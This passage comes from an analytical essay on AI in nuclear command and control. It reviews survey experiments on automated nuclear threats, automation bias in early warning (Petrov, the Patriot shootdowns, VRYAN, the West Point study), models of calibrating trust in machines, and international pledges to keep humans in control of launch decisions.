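| 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 | No, about 39 percent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 points | No significant effect |

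In the first sample, 20 percent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Yet between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. The second experiment dropped a sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. This weaker wording may explain why the difference in support was no longer significant. Contrary to what Schwartz and Horowitz expected, automation did not make the public in the first sample see Russia as more threatening or want more military spending. They suggest that fear of Russia was already too high to rise much.

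The result for MPs is the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz's theory is that people back down because they find an automated threat more believable, but the MPs backed down more without finding it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case, or that they may have thought a threat from a machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment tested neither explanation. Each of the 117 MPs also saw both versions, in random order, which provides more data from a small sample but draws attention to the difference between the versions.

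Some of the pressure came from Putin mentioning nuclear weapons at all. An earlier version of the study, *Out of the Loop* (2025), reports that the first sample also read a vaguer warning, with no explicit nuclear threat. After that warning, 54 percent supported crossing the line, compared with 45 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. A leader could therefore get part of the benefit by making an explicit nuclear threat, without automating the launch system.

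The larger problem is that the experiments assumed away the doubt from 2019. The citizens in the first sample read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was on. A real government would have to guess. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that no state would share its source code to prove its claim and that every state would have a reason to bluff. They reply that the claim only has to seem possible, and that public statements, intelligence or desperate circumstances could be enough for that. The surveys do not test this reply, because they did not vary how likely the system was to exist. If the effect shrank in proportion to belief, it would fall from 12.3 points to less than 4 for a government that put the chance that the system existed at 30 percent.

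### Leaders who want to keep control

Horowitz's 2026 article gives a strong reason to doubt that many leaders would try this. He argues that predictions of dangerous automation often ignore leaders' desire to avoid tying their hands, so that they can control escalation themselves. He cites Dan Reiter, whom Schwartz and Horowitz also quote. Reiter calls a computer that carries out a commitment perhaps "the most extreme form of tying hands". The threat would therefore be effective because it ties leaders' hands, which is the feature they most dislike. Schwartz and Horowitz agree that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. They expect the temptation to be greatest for a leader who fears being killed in a first strike or is losing a conventional war.

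Coercion complicates the original hypothesis, though. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces because a state that automates for protection should have less reason to do so once its forces are secure. But secure forces may do little to discourage a state from automating to seize territory. Russia could trust its submarines completely and still want its threats over Estonia to be more believable.

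Horowitz also expects the type of government to affect whether a state automates. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and some promote loyal people over capable ones to prevent coups. An autocrat may fear that soldiers who secretly oppose the regime would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons. Algorithms could reduce the number of people the ruler must rely on for a launch. Horowitz concedes that autocrats might be sceptical of automation at first, because they do not want to delegate power to machines either.

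Horowitz's argument is more convincing for systems that transmit the ruler's order without relying on officers, which increase the ruler's control, than for systems that decide by themselves when to launch. Those take control away from the ruler, who would still depend on the loyalty of the engineers who maintain them. The Soviet Union was an autocracy that feared a strike on its leadership, yet by most accounts its Perimeter system left the launch to human officers.

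### Evidence that would test the hypothesis

North Korea would be a poor test of why states automate because it is an autocracy with a vulnerable nuclear force and weaker conventional forces than its main opponents, so automation there would fit several explanations equally well. China may be more informative. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035. If the main motive for automating is doubt about the ability to retaliate, Chinese interest in risky automation should decline as the larger force becomes harder to destroy, but it should persist if the main motive is distrust of officers.

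To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to know how states run their warning centres and launch procedures, which are among their best-kept secrets. Public pledges of human control are easier to observe, and Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to make them, but a pledge may not match how a state's equipment works. An experiment could avoid some of these problems by giving officers from several countries the same crisis, telling a random half that a rival can track their submarines, and letting each officer choose how much authority to give a machine. The hypothesis would be doubtful if the two groups chose alike, or if a state with secure forces automated its launch decisions for protection while more vulnerable states kept theirs in human hands.

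## When people trust the machine too much or too little

A government that keeps a person in the loop relies on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or other evidence, makes the person less likely to catch them. An officer may pass on a false warning of attack simply because it came from a computer. A trust gap is the opposite problem, a reluctance to use a machine that performs better than people believe. It may lead the officer to ignore software that could have shown the warning was false.

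Suppose early-warning software raises ten false alarms over several years. An officer who checks each one against other evidence might send one up the chain of command, while a colleague who approves almost everything might send nine, even though both are in the loop. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

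### Errors with a reliable aid

Horowitz draws on flight-simulator research by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes their 1999 experiment, in which 80 student volunteers flew a basic simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could check it against indicators that were always right.

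Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that the aid did not announce, and errors of commission, following its advice when their training and the other indicators contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on the monitoring task. In a warning centre, an officer would make an error of omission by missing an attack that the software had not flagged, and an error of commission by reporting an attack that only the software had flagged.

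An automated aid can still help on balance. Another experiment, *Automation*, compared how people performed on the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused errors of omission, but people who had it did modestly better on the events where it worked. For nuclear warning, though, a small gain on ordinary days might not make up for one serious failure.

Adding a second person may not solve the problem. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events or follow bad advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow bad advice, but no less likely to miss events. In a study of professional pilots, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although those who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.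 Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so an officer's honest account of a false alarm might be unreliable.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. It had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, American Patriot units fought 11 engagements in that phase of the war, nine successfully against real missiles and two against these friendly aircraft.

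Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* recounts that the soldiers who fired on the Tornado were acting on the computer's recommendation and thought they were defending themselves. They had the authority to hold fire but didn't know enough to judge when they should. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience with Patriot, who later wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

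Horowitz uses the shootdowns as an example of automation bias, though they had other causes as well. CNAS (2017), introducing Hawley's report, blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), does not deny human error but puts more weight on software development. He argues that the choices of senior procurement officials and defence contractors were central to the accident risk. If Ding is right, training crews to be sceptical would address only the decision they have a few seconds to make, and would not fix software that mistakes aircraft for missiles.

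In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS *Vincennes*, made the opposite mistake and shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding counts the same incident as a software failure. On Kahn and colleagues' account, more suspicion of the computer would not have saved the airliner, though it might have saved the Tornado.

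### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported, with a confidence rating of "highest", that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, and he correctly reported a malfunction. Depp and Scharre (2024) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that he doubted the alert because five missiles were suspiciously few for an attack and the early-warning radars had not picked them up.

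Even with a very good warning system, most alarms can be false when an attack is unlikely. Suppose the satellites perform like the invented sensors in the earlier illustration, catching 99 percent of attacks and raising a false alarm 1 time in 1,000, but the chance of an attack at a given moment is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. In 10 million moments there would be 1,000 attacks. The satellites would detect 990 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real.

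If a separate radar with the same error rates also reports missiles, the probability of an attack rises from 9 to 99 percent. If the radar should be able to detect any missiles by then but doesn't, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. These figures assume that the two sensors fail independently. The United States requires two independent sensing methods to confirm a possible attack, which is called "dual phenomenology". Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also use two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. Two programs trained on the same simulated attacks might make the same mistake, and then the second alarm would add little evidence.

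Petrov's estimate of even odds was well above 9 percent. With the same satellites, it would imply that he had put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, which was not absurd in a tense autumn. In the earlier illustration of a state that expects to lose its whole arsenal, even odds are exactly the threshold for launching. Petrov's correct decision doesn't show how often other officers would make the same one.

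Horowitz worries that a future Petrov might leave the judgment to an AI system, or that a military that trusts its software might cut the post. The 2019 nuclear paper recommends helping such an officer with displays that report what the sensors detected, such as a "flash", rather than a conclusion such as "missile strike". A flash can have several causes, so the word prompts the officer to look for other evidence. Similarly, Depp and Scharre say that software that recognises a missile being fuelled should report "fueling", not "preparing to launch". But neutral wording leaves the officer to interpret the signal while the time for a decision runs out.

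### Software that advises leaders

Biased advice can also mislead leaders before any alarm sounds. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to help judge whether the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Horowitz and his co-authors cite VRYAN as a warning about using computers to support decisions. Soviet leaders already feared an attack, the intelligence fed into the program reflected that fear, and the results then seemed to confirm it.

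Invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose a program starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a rival is preparing to attack. It receives ten independent reports and treats each as three times as likely if the rival is preparing than if it isn't. The program then puts the chance at about 86 percent. But if intelligence officers send such reports whatever they see, because their superiors expect them, the reports contain no information and the chance should still be 1 in 10,000.

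A modern system could combine far more data than VRYAN, but the lack of real nuclear attacks to learn from is an even greater problem for predicting an attack than for early warning. Developers can test whether software recognises a rocket launch, but they have no comparable way to test whether it can distinguish a government that is about to start a nuclear war from one that is only frightened.

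Decision support can also reduce the number of people who could notice an error. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which combines data to identify targets. They performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand support staff.

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, judges that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. But he wants the Pentagon to use large language models to study how conflicts escalate. The VRYAN case is a reason for caution about that use, since a program can increase leaders' fears even if it has no power to launch.

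### Who follows bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how knowledge of AI affects people's reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether the adviser had finished testing and training.

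Horowitz and Kahn expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. They predicted that people with no background in AI would distrust it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with the most would come closest to the right balance. The chance that a participant switched answers after AI advice followed this pattern:

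| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

These figures measure reliance rather than error, because a switch to the right answer counts the same as a switch to the wrong one. Participants also had good reason to want help, since they got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5. The results for the highest level of AI knowledge depend on only the 25 people who answered both questions about AI correctly.

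Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to expect the public to differ from military personnel on this task. The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets followed incorrect advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The figures were 8.3 and 18.2 percent when Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with incorrect advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores and AI background.

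Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, so whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not seem to reduce the opposite error. That figure may be too high. Kahn and colleagues meant to count only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but they counted 516 for the cadets, close to the total number of rounds that should have had AI advice of any kind. That total is about 524, since 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and four of the nine conditions had an AI adviser. If they included rounds in which the adviser agreed, some cadets who kept a correct answer would appear to have rejected good advice.

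The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the experimenters had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the description did not show which adviser was better. Officers who respond to such descriptions are well calibrated only if the descriptions are true.

The experiment did not test whether West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were correct 77 percent of the time during practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission. Nuclear warning officers work under different conditions from both groups, since a convincing alarm may come once in a career and a mistake could start a war.

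### From overconfidence to calibration

In his 2026 article, Horowitz uses a three-stage model to explain why AI might increase nuclear risk at one time and reduce it at another. In the first stage, enthusiasm for AI exceeds its performance. Militaries may trust early-warning software too much, or take chances in a crisis because they overrate their AI surveillance. Horowitz thinks this stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability.

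Disappointment and accidents can then produce a trust gap while the technology keeps improving. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. In the nuclear case, officers might reject software that could give them time to recognise a false warning. With more experience, expectations move closer to actual performance. Horowitz calls this stage calibration, and both kinds of error are least likely during it.

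Horowitz calls the model "notional". Some technologies never go through a period of hype, and early accidents can turn a bureaucracy against a technology altogether. He also thinks a small trust gap could be useful in missile warning, because operators who slightly underrate a good system will keep checking it.

Calibrating trust may be especially hard in nuclear warning. Officers can learn from false alarms, but without real attacks they cannot learn how often the system would miss one. A major software update could also make their experience outdated. Greater reliability can encourage automation bias, so an officer who has seen the system get everything right for ten years may be the least prepared for its first serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

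Horowitz's main reply to the pessimists is that militaries want their systems to work. They test equipment, dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, and have good reason to train operators against automation bias. He expects the danger to be greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy an algorithm that still has serious reliability problems. He also notes that political leaders who expect wars to be fought at machine speed may want to adopt AI sooner than their officers do.

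Sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory suggests that caution cannot prevent every accident. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that one step quickly triggers the next, the failures can spread before anyone understands them. Testing can find a faulty sensor, but it cannot cover every combination of sensors, software, procedures and tired people, and a backup system might add new combinations.

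Horowitz does not say whether the theory is right. Adding AI looks inherently risky if luck prevented an accidental nuclear war in the past, but the risk may be manageable if the reason was planning and training. It is impossible to tell from the historical record which explanation is right, because even with a 1 percent chance of accidental nuclear war every year since the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, there would still have been a 46 percent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

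### Training and pledges of human control

Horowitz recommends training everyone who uses these systems, from warning officers to senior policymakers, in what the algorithms can and cannot do. Under the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 60 countries have endorsed, states should also train personnel to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but the earlier experiments suggest that training may not reduce errors of omission. Alberdi et al. (2009) add that training does not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

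Some governments have also promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a person in the loop, and Britain and France joined it in a statement on the need to "maintain human control" of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In Horowitz's account, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have made no such pledge.

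Depp and Scharre ask what the American promise would require in practice. Could an officer hand the president an algorithm's recommendation to launch, or would someone first have to understand the data and reach an independent judgment?

Two years later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call progress on pledges modest and describe the Chinese commitment as a valuable first step that still needs much work. They report that work on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems continues, but that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. American restraint on nuclear AI has therefore not been tested much yet.

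Pressure to automate could grow. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals to close gaps they perceive in their deterrence. Horowitz proposes that states agree to keep a human in control of launch decisions even if they use AI for warning or surveillance. He concedes that a state with a vulnerable arsenal may refuse, because it may value an automatic response more than it fears an accident. A state that signed could still keep much of its automation. Even a system like the Soviet Perimeter might comply if a human officer gave the final order.
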